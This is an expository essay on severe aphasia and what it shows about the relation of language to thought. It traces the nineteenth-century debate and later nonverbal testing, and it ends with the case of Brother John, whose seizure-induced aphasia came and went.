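# Severe aphasia and what it shows about language, thought and experience

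## What severe aphasia takes away, and what can be asked of it

Aphasia is the loss or impairment of language caused by brain damage, usually on the left side. It can affect speaking, understanding speech, reading and writing, in almost any combination. In its most severe form, it leaves a person unable to produce or understand a sentence, spoken or written. People with aphasia this severe are awake and may recognize their families and know their way around the house, but they cannot say what they are thinking or understand a question about it. Physicians have argued since the nineteenth century about how much thought these patients retain.

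The argument bears on an older one about whether people think in words. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, quote Socrates, who said that the soul, when thinking, seemed to him to be just talking. They argue from their patients that language supports complex reasoning. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, quote Aristotle, who held that words differ between peoples but the mental acts they signify do not. They conclude, also partly from patients with aphasia, that logical reasoning neither uses nor requires language. Much of this disagreement depends on which patients each group tested and on what a patient's failure or success can prove.

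### The disorder and its main types

Stroke is the leading cause of aphasia. About a third of stroke survivors have it, according to NIDCD's *Aphasia* (2024), a fact sheet from the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders. According to ASHA's *Aphasia*, the clinical guide of the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, 25 to 50% of strokes cause it. Head injuries, tumours, brain surgery and infections can also cause aphasia. Some dementias can too, but they sooner or later impair other abilities along with language, which makes it hard to tell from these patients what language alone contributes.

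Aphasia is a disorder of language itself, and it can affect signed languages as well as spoken ones. MedLink Neurology, a reference work for neurologists, distinguishes it from problems with hearing, voluntary control of the mouth, memory and attention, which can also disrupt conversation. A patient with weak speech muscles may be unintelligible but still write normally.

Clinicians first sort the aphasias by whether speech is still fluent. A patient with Broca's aphasia is not fluent. She speaks with great effort and leaves out small words, so she may say "Walk dog" for "I will take the dog for a walk". She understands much of what others say and usually knows how impaired her own speech is. A patient with Wernicke's aphasia speaks in long, fluent sentences that carry little meaning, such as an example from NIDCD that begins "You know that smoodle pinkered". He has trouble understanding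 what others say and often does not notice his own mistakes.

Two other fluent types are narrower. A person with conduction aphasia can talk and can understand fairly well, but stumbles when asked to repeat "the cat chased the bird". A person with anomic aphasia mainly has trouble finding words. He may look at a knife, explain what it is for and mime the cutting, but still be unable to name it. Global aphasia matters most for the question of thought. The National Aphasia Association's *What are the types of aphasia?* defines it as severe problems with speaking, understanding, reading and writing. The patient may have a few words left, or one phrase that comes out on every occasion, and may not understand even simple words. Facial expression, gesture and tone of voice can remain.

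ASHA warns that a patient may fit none of these types, and that symptoms can change with recovery. Global aphasia in the first week after a stroke typically becomes milder within a year. Much of the evidence comes from the few patients who still have global aphasia many years later.

### How examiners measure the loss

The Western Aphasia Battery, a common test, combines scores for spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one number from 0 to 100. Anyone who scores above 93.7 counts as not aphasic. *Distinct brain morphometry patterns revealed by deep learning improve prediction of aphasia severity*, a study of 213 stroke patients, classes scores up to 25 as very severe, up to 50 as severe, up to 75 as moderate, and from there to 93.7 as mild.

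A single score or diagnosis can hide a good deal about what a patient has lost, so one has to look at the separate tests. *Audiovisual integration of speech in a patient with Broca's Aphasia* gives the full scores of two patients in the moderate band, ML, who was diagnosed with Broca's aphasia, and MK, who was diagnosed with Wernicke's. They received different diagnoses because their fluency scores differed by two points out of ten. ML did better on yes/no questions, as his diagnosis would suggest. But when the examiner asked for a sequence of actions, ML scored 28 out of 80 and MK scored 35, even though Wernicke's is the diagnosis associated with poor comprehension.

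The simplest task is naming. In the Comprehensive Aphasia Test, a British battery, the patient sees 24 line drawings and must name each within five seconds for full marks. In a test of single-word comprehension, the patient hears "goat" and points to one of four pictures: a goat, a sheep, a coat and a dress. The sheep is included to detect errors of meaning, and the coat to detect errors of sound.

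Testing whether patients understand sentences takes more care, because they can work out many sentences from the words alone. Anyone who knows the words "girl", "ate" and "apple" knows who ate what. But in "The diver splashed the dolphin", an example from Kean and colleagues, either could splash the other, so only the grammar shows who did what. Researchers call such sentences reversible. The patient chooses between pictures of the two events, and a patient who understands the words but not the grammar can only guess.

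This test changed what neurologists believed about agrammatism, the loss of the ability to build or interpret sentence structure. According to *Grammatical Parallelism in Aphasia*, until the 1970s they thought it impaired only production and left comprehension intact. Then experimenters gave agrammatic patients sentences they could not interpret by guesswork, and many failed to understand them. Such problems are easy to miss in conversation, and Bastiaanse and Prins observe in the textbook chapter *Aphasia* that they sometimes come to light only through testing.

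Word comprehension is much better preserved. *How object naming dissociates from repetition and comprehension impairments* (Anderson, Bruce and colleagues, 2026) examined 382 stroke survivors who scored below the normal range on at least one of five language tests. Of these, 67% scored below the normal range on sentence comprehension and 66% on naming, but only 20% on word comprehension.

The same unevenness appears in far more severe cases. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) tested two men with global aphasia, S.A., aged 68, and P.R., aged 70. S.A. had lived with the condition for more than 22 years and P.R. for more than 14.

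| Test | Items | Expected from guessing | S.A. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a spoken word to a picture | 66 | 16.5 | 60 | 61 |
| Match a written word to a picture | 66 | 16.5 | 62 | 66 |
| Name a picture aloud | 60 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Write the name of a picture | 60 | – | 24 | 2 |
| Match a spoken reversible sentence to a picture | 100 | 50 | 49 | 38 |
| Match a written reversible sentence to a picture | 100 | 50 | 42 | 49 |
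| Judge whether a written sentence is grammatical | 40 | 20 | 26 | 21 |

Both men recognise words such as "man", "lion" and "kill" when they hear or read them, but neither can tell "the man kills the lion" from "the lion kills the man". They fail with both spoken and written sentences, so poor hearing or poor sight does not explain it. Limited short-term memory probably does not explain it either. One man could hold three digits in mind and the other four, against about six for healthy people of their age, and Ivanova and colleagues argue that this is enough for such a short sentence. S.A. scored 26 out of 40 in the last row, which is better than chance, so he may retain some trace of grammar, as global aphasia is severe but seldom total.

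### What "language" can mean

These two men have lost speech, in the sense of saying what they mean aloud, and nearly all use of grammar. They can still recognise a fair number of words, though not a full vocabulary. When judging whether pairs of words were synonyms, they scored between 113 and 145 out of 160, where guessing gives 80.

Which of these losses matters depends on the theory being tested. If thoughts have a structure that only the grammar of a natural language can supply, then a person without grammar should be unable to reason, and S.A. and P.R. are excellent test cases, however many nouns they still know. The two men are weak evidence about the theory that a person needs particular words to have particular thoughts, such as the word "seven" to think about seven things, because they may well still have those words.

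Inner speech, the silent talk that many people notice in their heads, is another sense of "language" and is harder to test. Baldo and colleagues suggest that it may help people reason, together with verbal working memory, the capacity to hold words in mind for a few seconds. A patient who cannot speak cannot easily report whether words still run through his head, and his silence does not prove that they are gone. S.A. could not say any of the 60 names but wrote 24 of them, so he evidently still had access to some words he could not say.

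Bastiaanse and Prins define aphasia as occurring after the period of language development, so people with aphasia have already learned a language. A man who has a stroke at 48 has used language for more than four decades, which may have given him concepts and habits of reasoning that remain after he loses grammar. His case can show what an adult mind does without language, but not that the mind would have developed the same way without it. Kean and colleagues expressly leave open the role of language in childhood learning. Studying that role requires people who grew up without language, such as the woman whom Baldo and colleagues call "Chelsea", who was deaf from birth and was not exposed to a language until she was 32.

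### What a lost or spared ability proves

Three imaginary patients take two tests. One test uses reversible sentences. The other is matrix reasoning, where the patient finds the figure that completes a geometric pattern, a task that requires no words.

Ann guesses at the sentences but completes the patterns as well as other people her age. Neurologists call this a dissociation, meaning that one ability is lost while another is spared. Her case alone refutes the claim that every adult needs grammar to complete such patterns. It does not yet show that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, because sentences may simply be the harder task, which any general weakening of the brain would impair first.

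Bill understands the sentences but fails the patterns. If sentences were merely harder, we wouldn't expect to find someone like him. Together, Ann and Bill show a double dissociation, meaning that either ability can be lost while the other remains. This is much better evidence than Ann's case alone that the two abilities depend on at least partly separate mechanisms.

Carol fails both tests. We can't tell from her scores whether losing her grammar left her unable to reason or the stroke destroyed the two abilities separately. A stroke kills whatever tissue the blocked or burst artery supplied, so if the areas for grammar and for pattern reasoning are next to each other, one stroke can destroy both, even if neither ever depended on the other. Kean and colleagues make this point about studies in which patients with worse language also reason worse. They add that this is why researchers generally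 treat dissociations as more informative than associations.

Dissociations have weaknesses of their own. Among the patients of Anderson and colleagues, 24 were impaired on naming but on none of the other four tests, while 131 named objects normally but had trouble with repetition or comprehension. This is formally a double dissociation, but 93 patients had exactly one impairment, in repetition or comprehension, and in all but one of them it was among the mildest. A mild deficit can be an artefact of the test's cutoff. The cutoff for "aphasic" was the lowest 5% of scores from just 27 healthy people, so a man who was always poor at naming may fall below it without having lost any ability. This is a small concern in severe aphasia, but there the damage tends to be large and several abilities are usually impaired together.

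The most informative patients, who have a profound loss of language but some other ability clearly intact, are rare. Kean and colleagues tested two because, they argue, the remaining language tissue in a milder case might still be doing the reasoning. That is a fair reason for testing so few. Two patients can't show how most people with severe aphasia fare, but they are enough for a counterexample if their language loss is real and their reasoning is properly compared with that of healthy people, which takes special statistics when patients are assessed one at a time.

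### Using language, needing it, and having experience

Researchers usually study whether healthy adults use language when they think by scanning their brains while they solve problems. They look for activity in the language network, the mainly left-sided areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonwords. To find out whether adults need language to think, researchers study patients who have lost it. The two answers can differ, just as a child may count on her fingers but still be able to count with her hands tied. Ivanova and colleagues put both answers in their title with the phrase "recruited but not required". Recovery complicates the comparison, because S.A. and P.R. had many years to find new ways of doing things and may not do them as they did before they lost language.

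Experience here means phenomenal consciousness, or there being something it is like to see red or have a toothache. Gainotti (2021), in *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?*, lists it separately from problem-solving among the things language might shape. Several of the thinkers he reviews hold that language makes consciousness possible. Others claim less. The linguist Ray Jackendoff, for instance, holds that inner speech helps people attend to the abstract and relational parts of their thought. If the stronger view means that consciousness requires language the person still has, a patient with global aphasia would feel nothing at all. On Jackendoff's view, she would be less able to attend to abstract matters but would still feel a toothache as before.

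Tests of reasoning do not show which of these views is right. A person can be in pain without working anything out, and much of the brain's work, including much of what goes into recognising an object, happens without awareness. A high score on a pattern test is therefore evidence of reasoning, but it is evidence of experience only if we also assume that nobody could reason in that way without being conscious. That assumption is plausible for a human being who sits at a table and chooses an answer, but the score does not establish it. More direct evidence would have to come from people who lost their language, recovered it and could then describe what it had been like.

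## The first dispute over whether aphasic patients still think, 1843 to 1992

### Lordat's report and Trousseau's objection

Jacques Lordat, a professor of medicine at Montpellier, had already written about loss of speech before he lost his own to an illness in 1825. He recovered, and in 1843 he published an account of the experience. *The Subjective Perspective of Language Impairment in Aphasia*, a doctoral thesis on autobiographies by people with aphasia, quotes his description of two difficulties. He chose wrong words, asking for a handkerchief when he wanted a book, though he noticed the mistake as soon as he made it. He also had trouble understanding other people because he could not grasp the meaning of the sounds fast enough to keep up.

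Lordat also claimed that his thinking had gone on as before, and his contemporaries paid most attention to this claim. For example, he reported that he could go over all the ideas in the Christian doxology, "Glory be to the Father, and to the Son, and to the Holy Spirit", though he could not recall any of its words. He concluded that thought can do without words, which was provocative in France, where many philosophers took thought to be a product of speech.

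Two earlier writers had reported something similar after much shorter attacks. Spalding, a German theologian, was writing a receipt when he found that he could neither think of the next words nor form the letters. His speech then came out as "shapeless monstrous words". He wrote in 1783 that his religious and philosophical convictions had stayed with him throughout. In 1784 the French astronomer de Fouchy described how, at table the day after a bad fall, he had said words other than the ones he meant for about a minute. He wrote that his organs of thought had seemed to be in their natural state.

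Such reports also had a theory to go with them, which *The Early History of Aphasia* (Prins and Bastiaanse, 2006) traces to Gesner, an eighteenth-century German physician. He held that aphasia is a failure to connect ideas with words, not a decline of intellect. His patient K.D., aged 73, used the invented word "Zettejuset" for more than a thousand different things. Gesner took this to mean that K.D. still had the different ideas and had lost only the ability to distinguish them in speech.

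Lordat's testimony is stronger evidence than Spalding's or de Fouchy's, since his illness lasted longer and affected his understanding of speech as well as his own talking. It is still weak evidence about how well he reasoned. Nobody tested him at the time, he published eighteen years later, and people can feel that their thoughts are clear when they are not, as in dreams. He also had a motive to report that his thinking was intact, because he taught that a person's inner self does not decline with the body. His report is better evidence that he went on having experiences, which he could hardly have remembered otherwise. He also never lost language completely, since he could tell that "handkerchief" was the wrong word.

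Armand Trousseau, the most sought-after clinician in Paris, disputed Lordat's claim in the 1860s. He defined aphasia as the loss of the ability to express thoughts through speech and, in most cases, through writing and gesture. He held that the disorder consistently damaged intelligence, and memory in particular, according to Walusinski's *Armand Trousseau (1801–1867), a neurologist before neurology* (2020). Lecours and Joanette's *Linguistic and Other Psychological Aspects of Paroxysmal Aphasia* (1980) quotes his best-known line on the subject, which translates as "the aphasic will always limp in intelligence."

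A patient who has lost only his words should still be able to mime what he wants, so if he cannot, he seems to have lost more than words. But miming also requires planning and carrying out a deliberate movement, and a stroke on the left side of the brain can impair that too.

Lordat and Trousseau disagreed more in tone than in substance. A patient whose thinking is impaired can still think, and Lordat never took a test that could have detected an impairment in his own thinking. Their evidence also differed, because Lordat described his own case after he recovered, whereas Trousseau observed many patients while they were still ill, and most of them could not tell him what they were thinking.

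### The case for a spared intellect

The question soon became tied to how the brain is organised. Lantéri-Laura, in *Aphasia and Inner Language*, describes an old quarrel between localisers, who thought that different areas of the cortex do different jobs, and unitarians, who thought that the cortex works as a whole. The physiologist Pierre Flourens, for example, maintained in 1842 that the effect of a brain injury depends on its size, not its location. On his view, any injury large enough to abolish language should also dull the rest of the mind, whereas on the localisers' view a small injury in the right spot could remove language alone.

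Paul Broca, the Parisian surgeon who in 1861 placed the faculty of speech in the left frontal lobe, had a patient named Leborgne who seemed still able to think, though he answered nearly every question with the syllable "tan". When Broca asked how long he had been in the hospital, Leborgne opened one hand four times and then held up a single finger, for 21 years. He failed to answer some other questions for which a gesture would have been enough. Broca accepted that Leborgne's intelligence had suffered, but thought he had more than enough left to speak. Trousseau disputed where Broca had located speech. Among the cases he had collected, he counted 14 that agreed with Broca and 18 that did not.

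Leborgne could follow most of what Broca said to him, so his case can't show what a person can do without understanding language. Lecours and Joanette think he almost certainly had what neurologists now call global aphasia at first and later regained some comprehension.

Carl Wernicke, who in 1874 described the fluent aphasia now named after him, thought that defining aphasia as a form of intellectual decline would badly bias research on it. This is good advice, though not evidence that the intellect is spared. If physicians define aphasia as including a loss of intelligence, they will find that loss in every aphasic patient, because they will give patients who reason well some other diagnosis.

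The most detailed defence came from Jules Dejerine, a French neurologist and one of the strictest localisers. He held that people think in two ways, with images of things or with images of words. He called thinking with images of words inner language, roughly what people now call inner speech, and used it to divide the aphasias into two groups.

In what he called pure aphasia, inner language is intact and only one means of understanding or producing words has failed. A patient with the motor form cannot pronounce a word, but he can squeeze the examiner's hand once for each of its syllables, which he could not do unless he still had the word in his head. Lantéri-Laura compares him to a traveller who cannot make himself understood because he does not know the local language, but who can still think in his mother tongue. In cortical aphasia, the damage reaches inner language itself, as if the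 traveller had begun to lose his mother tongue too.

Dejerine thought that even in cortical aphasia the patient's intelligence is normal at first. He believed that it weakens if the aphasia lasts, partly because the patient is cut off from news of the world and partly because he has lost his inner language. As evidence, Dejerine cited young patients from his private practice who had recovered from motor aphasia and gone back to occupations that required much intelligence.

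Dejerine's evidence shows less than he wanted. A man's return to demanding work after recovering from aphasia shows that his intelligence was not permanently damaged, but it does not show how he reasoned while aphasic. Dejerine wrote that the patient's intelligence "returns completely", so it must have been reduced before, and he took its return as proof that intelligence depends to some degree on images of words. He therefore belongs in the first camp only with a qualification, although he rejected the idea that aphasia is a kind of dementia.

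### Marie and the meaning of "aphasia"

Pierre Marie, another Paris neurologist, attacked this whole scheme in 1906. He argued that there is only one aphasia, the kind Wernicke had described, and that it always involves some loss of comprehension. In his view, what other physicians called Broca's aphasia was the same disorder with anarthria added, his term for a loss of articulate speech. He maintained that these patients had lost more than language and had a sizeable deficit, above all "in the stock of things learned through didactic methods".

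In one demonstration that used hardly any language, he asked a professional cook who had aphasia to fry an egg, and the man did it badly. This is a flawed test of intelligence because damage to the left side of the brain often causes apraxia, an inability to carry out practised actions correctly or in the right order although the muscles still work. A cook with apraxia would spoil the egg even if he knew exactly what frying it required.

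Marie and Dejerine debated the question at three meetings of the French Society of Neurology in 1908 without settling it, partly because they used the same words for different patients. Lecours and Joanette point out that clinicians would now call the patients Marie described as having Broca's aphasia globally aphasic. Dejerine considered a patient who could not speak but understood everything an excellent example of aphasia with the intellect preserved. Marie would have said that such a patient had anarthria, not aphasia. His definition therefore excluded the patients most likely to reason well, while Dejerine's included many whose language was largely intact. The two men disagreed less about severely impaired patients than their debate suggests.

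In 1906, Marie wrote that even a limited injury to Wernicke's area brings on the complete syndrome. During the First World War, he and Charles Foix examined young soldiers with gunshot wounds to the brain, and they came to accept that some parts of language can fail more than others. This concession concerned the varieties of aphasia and left open whether aphasia spares the intellect.

### Jackson, Finkelnburg, Head and Goldstein

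Other physicians doubted that language and thought could be separated as cleanly as either side assumed. In the 1860s and 1870s, the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson noticed that patients who could not produce a single sentence could still swear when they were angry. He inferred that they still had words but could no longer use them to state something, which he called propositionising. Jackson thought speech was part of thought because people state things to themselves as well as to others. In his view, a speechless patient could still recognise things and form images of them, but would be impaired in any thinking that required propositions.

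In 1870 the German physician Ferdinand Finkelnburg proposed that aphasia might be only the most conspicuous part of a broader loss of the ability to use or understand symbols of any kind, which he suggested calling asymbolia. Some of his patients had trouble with conventional signs that are not words, such as the sign of the cross. His proposal explains why a patient might fail at gesture and speech together. But it also predicts that the two should always fail together, so even one patient who cannot speak but mimes freely counts against it.

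Henry Head, a follower of Jackson, tried in his 1926 book to define the deficit precisely using standard tasks, which he gave mainly to men wounded in the First World War. In one, he sat facing the patient and touched, for example, his own left eye with his right hand, and the patient had to copy him. Many patients used the wrong hand or touched the wrong side. They did much better when they and Head both looked into a mirror and they copied his reflection.

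Head argued that copying a reflection is direct imitation, whereas a patient who faces the examiner has to put the movement into a form such as "right hand, left eye" before he can repeat it. He believed that aphasia impairs this intermediate step, whether it uses words or other symbols. It follows, in Gainotti's summary, that patients should manage tasks they can do by perception alone but fail when they must use symbols somewhere between conceiving an act and completing it.

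Patients may instead fail when facing the examiner because they have trouble with spatial relations. In that position they must also mentally rotate the examiner's body, which they don't need to do with the mirror. Head's comparison therefore does not separate spatial difficulties from difficulties with symbols.

The German neurologist Kurt Goldstein also looked for a single underlying loss. With the psychologist Adhémar Gelb, he gave patients a heap of coloured wools and asked for all the red ones. Healthy people put pale pinks and dark crimsons together without hesitation. A patient with a severe naming disorder might accept only skeins that almost exactly matched the one in his hand. Goldstein concluded that the patient saw each shade well but could no longer treat it as an example of a category. He called this a loss of the "abstract attitude", the ability to step back from what one sees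 and apply a general concept or rule to it. On this theory, the patient lacks both the word "red" and the category because he has lost this ability, so the missing word does not explain his concrete thinking.

Egon Weigl devised a sorting test that made the same idea easier to score. The patient groups pieces that differ in shape and colour, for instance by colour, and then must group them again on another principle. Someone who cannot stop sorting by colour fails. But the examiner has to convey the request to sort again, and a patient with severe aphasia who has not understood it looks just like one who cannot think of a second principle.

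The evidence for these theories lacked an adequate comparison with brain-damaged patients who did not have aphasia. In a later example, the neurologist Eberhard Bay asked patients to model objects and found that aphasic patients often left out the features that make an object recognisable. He took this for a defect of concepts. But as Gainotti observes, Bay gave no figures for brain-damaged patients without aphasia, so we cannot tell whether aphasia impairs modelling or whether almost any brain injury does.

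### Tests without words

In a large American study, the neurologist Theodore Weisenburg and the psychologist Katharine McBride gave the same nonverbal tests to aphasic patients, patients with brain injuries but no aphasia, and healthy people. Their book *Aphasia* (1935) reports the results for 60 aphasic patients and 85 people with healthy brains, along with the brain-injured comparison group. The tests were standardised, and the study also included verbal ones. On the nonverbal tests, some aphasic patients did as well as healthy people and others did far worse, and a patient's type of aphasia did not reliably predict how well they did.

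From the 1960s onwards, Ennio De Renzi and his colleagues in Italy chose tests that could distinguish between kinds of failure. One was Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test with 36 items and six choices each, so a patient who guesses should get about six right. They also used Weigl's sorting test and tasks about the properties of familiar things. In one task, patients coloured in drawings of objects, which required knowing each object's usual colour.

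According to Gainotti, aphasic patients did consistently worse on the matrices, on Weigl's test and on the tasks about objects. Patients with damage to the right side of the brain instead failed at harder kinds of perception, such as matching colours, telling meaningless sounds apart and picking out figures drawn on top of one another. This contrast rules out the simplest explanation, that the aphasic patients scored worse because they were more ill or more tired than the others. It also makes it unlikely that they coloured objects wrongly because of poor eyesight.

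In a 1973 paper on brain areas critical for intelligence tests, Anna Basso, De Renzi and colleagues asked whether these patients failed because of their aphasia, again using Raven's matrices. Patients with aphasia scored lower on average than patients with left-sided damage who had no aphasia. If loss of language were the cause, the patients with the most severe aphasia should have scored lowest, but the scores did not follow the severity of the aphasia. Basso and her colleagues therefore proposed that a region needed for several kinds of intellectual task overlaps with the language areas, so that one stroke often damages both.

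Gainotti and his coworkers took a position in between, suspecting that nonverbal failures go with the loss of word meanings, one component of aphasia, and have little to do with disorders of speech sounds. A patient who no longer knows how a lemon differs from an orange may both misunderstand the word "lemon" and colour a drawing of one wrongly. A total score for the severity of aphasia could easily hide this connection, since it mixes word meaning with fluency and repetition. The idea fits the tasks about objects very well, but it fits the matrices less well because their patterns do not represent anything.

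In 1966 the American psychologist Aaron Smith described a surgical case that provided evidence no stroke could. Surgeons had removed the entire left hemisphere of E.C., a right-handed man of 47, because of a tumour. At first E.C. could say little beyond oaths and short emotional phrases, much as Jackson would have predicted. Over the following months he regained some speech and a fair amount of comprehension, and he could sing familiar songs. He did far better on nonverbal tests than on verbal ones.

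E.C.'s right hemisphere was responsible for everything he could still do, including reasoning, since no surviving tissue in the left-sided language areas could have contributed. But he understood a good deal of what people told him, so his case shows reasoning without the left hemisphere, not reasoning without language. A growing tumour may also shift functions to the other hemisphere, so by the time of the operation his right hemisphere may already have been doing work that it does not do in most people.

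Few of these studies concentrated on patients with global aphasia, who mattered most to the dispute. Many examiners left these patients out because they could not follow the instructions. In *Cognition in global aphasia* (1992), Marjon van Mourik and colleagues put together a battery of tests for them, covering attention, memory, nonverbal reasoning and the recognition of pictures and sounds, to find out which patients could benefit from language therapy. Patients with the same diagnosis differed greatly. Some had kept enough of their other abilities to begin work on language directly, while others had such widespread difficulties that the researchers recommended training attention and similar skills first.

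### Why averages and individuals disagreed

Differences this large explain how both camps could be right about what they had seen. Suppose healthy people of a certain age score 30 out of 36 on the coloured matrices, and an examiner tests ten patients with severe aphasia. Six score 30 and four score 12. The average is 22.8, well below normal, so the examiner can truthfully report that aphasic patients reason poorly as a group. But six of the ten score normally, and they are counterexamples to the claim that everyone needs language to solve the matrices.

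The average is still a useful guide to what a physician can expect of the next patient on the ward. The physician should take Trousseau's warning seriously and not assume that this patient will think as clearly as Lordat said he did. Later group studies have also found lower reasoning scores among people with aphasia.

The first camp had trouble finding exceptional patients whose language was really gone. Those who most impressed it had usually recovered, like Lordat, or had kept much of their comprehension, like Leborgne. It also had difficulty going beyond single cases. Lantéri-Laura points out that proving a general claim requires a series of similar cases, and pure cases are too rare to form one.

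In 1980 Lecours and Joanette could still list authorities on both sides. Lordat, Broca, Wernicke and Dejerine held that aphasic patients could still think, while Trousseau, Marie, Head, Goldstein and Bay disagreed. Lecours and Joanette sided with the first group, largely because of Brother John, a man with epilepsy whose aphasia came and went, but they added a reservation that few earlier disputants had made. They were satisfied that he could deal sensibly with the situations he met during an attack, but less sure that he could have sat with his eyes closed and reflected on a treatise by Thomas Aquinas.

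## A man whose aphasia came and went: Brother John, 1980

Brother John lost his language for hours at a time and always got it back, so physicians could examine him during his spells of aphasia and ask him about them afterwards. Lecours and Joanette, who worked in Montreal, did this for five years. Nobody had tested Lordat while he was ill, and Leborgne never recovered enough to describe his illness.

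Brother John was 50 and belonged to a religious order. He had left school after ten years but continued to educate himself, and he worked on the order's periodical, where he read and answered up to 55 letters a day. He spoke little besides French, despite long exposure to Italian and English.

### Aphasia caused by seizures

An epileptic seizure is a sudden, excessive electrical discharge in the brain. If the discharge stays in one area, its effects depend on what that area does, so a seizure in the language areas can cause aphasia. This is called paroxysmal aphasia. It usually lasts a few minutes, and the person mostly has trouble finding words. In most cases consciousness changes first and other symptoms appear too, so it is hard to tell how much of the person's silence comes from losing language. Brother John was exceptional because his spells seemed to affect almost nothing but language.

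His short spells lasted from less than a minute to about five minutes and could come five times a day. During them he felt strange, kept quiet and did not understand what people said. Many came while he was at his desk answering letters, so he knew they disrupted his reading and writing as well.

His long spells came 12 to 15 times a year and lasted from 1 to 11 hours, three or four on average. He had compared their dates with various calendars and found no pattern, though he suspected that departures from a quiet and virtuous life set them off. A long spell could make him sleepy, but he could fight off the sleepiness and stay conscious throughout.

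Electrical recordings from his scalp were fairly consistent with this picture. They were normal when he was awake between spells. When he was awake but still severely aphasic after a seizure, they showed abnormal activity over the left side of the brain, strongest over the front and middle of the temporal lobe. This activity also spread to neighbouring areas, so the disturbance may not have been confined to language areas.

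### A long spell, phase by phase

Some long spells began with trouble finding words and grew worse until about the midpoint. Others, which usually began soon after he woke up, were at their worst from the start. After the worst point, both kinds followed much the same course.

At the peak he said nothing or almost nothing. He understood so little that he could not tell French from a foreign language, spoken or written, although he still recognised familiar voices. His speech was sparse when it began to return, and sometimes mumbled or slurred. His articulation took about half an hour to recover. A neurologist who met him at this stage would have diagnosed global aphasia.

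He then began to speak more, but much of what he said was invented words. When the examiner showed him a picture of a telephone, he immediately pointed to the telephone in his room, but called it something like "tuware". He used this word and close variants in every spell the researchers observed, and was surprised when they told him so later. He still understood others poorly, so this phase resembled Wernicke's aphasia. Yet he could recite long prayers almost without error, much as Jackson's patients could still swear. He wrote little at this stage, but his writing was easier to understand than his speech, and he would reach for pencil and paper unprompted.

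The jargon faded after about an hour. He then often knew which word he wanted but got its sounds wrong and tried several times to correct them, as people with conduction aphasia do. He also sometimes confused similar-sounding words when listening. In one test he correctly picked out an apple, an orange and a strawberry from pictures of six fruits but confused the French words for "rake" and "raft", which differ by one consonant.

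The last phase resembled anomic aphasia. He understood nearly everything but still had trouble finding words and spelling them. When shown a picture of a chair, he said he was sitting on one, laughed, and explained that it was certainly not a ladder. He found the word only when the examiner began a sentence for him to finish. Four and a half hours into another spell, he took more than eight minutes to write down a dictated three-sentence news item and made many spelling mistakes.

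Lecours and Joanette saw some support for Pierre Marie's view that there is only one aphasia, since Brother John passed through four supposedly different types in a few hours. But some parts of his language recovered before others, which they took as evidence against Marie's early version of that view. For example, he could repeat words normally before he could understand speech normally.

The sequence matters even more for the question of thought, because Brother John might understand most of what he heard three hours into a spell, though he understood almost nothing at its peak. Anything he did during a spell is therefore evidence about thought without language only if we know how much language he had at that moment.

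### What the researchers could observe

The most exact result comes from arithmetic. About three hours into a long spell, when his speech and writing were recovering but still abnormal, Brother John did 12 written sums in three to four minutes and got 11 right, including 13 × 21 and 144 ÷ 12. For 35 − 17 he wrote 28, the answer one gets by borrowing a ten and forgetting to take it away. He had as much trouble repeating numbers and reading them aloud as he did with words, so he could evidently calculate with numbers that he could not reliably say. Because he was already recovering, the result does not show that he could have done the sums at the peak of the spell.

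Once the peak had passed, he copied the examiner's gestures normally, including meaningless ones and movements of the mouth and face. This makes it unlikely that he had apraxia at that stage. Apraxia may have been the reason Marie's cook fried an egg badly. Brother John also recognised objects by sight and touch. A few sounds puzzled him, including the grunting of pigs and the familiar noise of a typewriter, and his copy of a drawing of a cube was not perfect. These small failures could mean that the seizures also slightly affected abilities other than language.

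He did other activities when he understood very little. To pass the time, he cut up cigarette boxes very precisely and joined the pieces with elastic bands into elaborate constructions. He could also operate a lift, tune a radio and use a tape recorder. Using the recorder meant inserting a cassette, plugging in the microphone and pressing the right buttons, though he once forgot to press "record".

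Between spells, the researchers asked him to tape his own speech during the next severe one, try to write a few words at its peak and have someone tell them that it had begun. He followed these instructions days or weeks later. To alert the researchers, he handed another person a note he had written in advance, with an explanation and telephone numbers.

This is better evidence of thought than the sums, because he did it in severe spells and the resulting tapes and messages did not depend on his memory. He had to recognise the situation he had been told about, remember what he had agreed to do and do it unprompted. But he had understood the instructions and written the note while his language was normal, so this shows that he could carry out a plan without language, but not that he could have devised it that way.

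### The Swiss hotel and the telephone

His most famous achievement took place far from any examiner. Lecours and Joanette evidently had the story from Brother John himself.

He was travelling by train from Italy to Switzerland, and his aphasia was at its height soon after he reached his stop, a small town he had never visited. He realised he had arrived and collected his suitcases, then showed his ticket to an attendant and left the station. He could not read signs, so he had to find a hotel mostly or entirely from other clues. At the desk he showed the bracelet that identified him as a medical patient, and the clerk gestured that there was no room.

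He looked for a second hotel, found one and showed his bracelet again. This time the receptionist nodded and gestured that she had a room. He handed her his passport, open at the page with the details she needed for her form. She mimed asking whether he wanted to lie down, and he indicated that he did.

He was too miserable to rest for long, and then he became hungry. He found the hotel restaurant but could not read the menu. He pointed to a line he expected to be neither a starter nor a dessert, and hoped for something he liked. The waiter brought fish, which he particularly disliked. He ate the potatoes and other vegetables, drank a bottle of mineral water, went back to his room, unlocked the door and slept. When he woke hours later, he could speak normally. Feeling foolish, he went to the receptionist and explained everything.

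Some of this was routine, since travellers show tickets and hand over passports without much thought. Lecours and Joanette also suspect that he had thought about getting off at the next stop before the spell became severe. His use of the menu is harder to explain as habit. He could not read the dishes, so he guessed where the main courses would be from what he knew about how menus are arranged. Language had helped him acquire that knowledge, but he could still use it during the spell. He also had to deal with the first clerk's refusal, which he could not have planned for on the train.

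On another occasion the telephone rang during a spell and he had to answer it. He repeated "Allo!" louder and louder, and later explained that he wanted the caller to think the line was faulty. If so, he was working out what someone who could not see him would believe, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. But a man with aphasia may also repeat a word because it is the only one he can produce. A listener could not have told the difference, so his explanation is the only evidence that he did it deliberately.

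He also dealt with visitors he was expecting when a spell began. He made a colleague understand his request to take them to the cafeteria and keep them company through dinner. Here too he needed to consider what other people knew and wanted, though it helped that the colleague had already heard about the visit.

### Inner speech, errors and sadness

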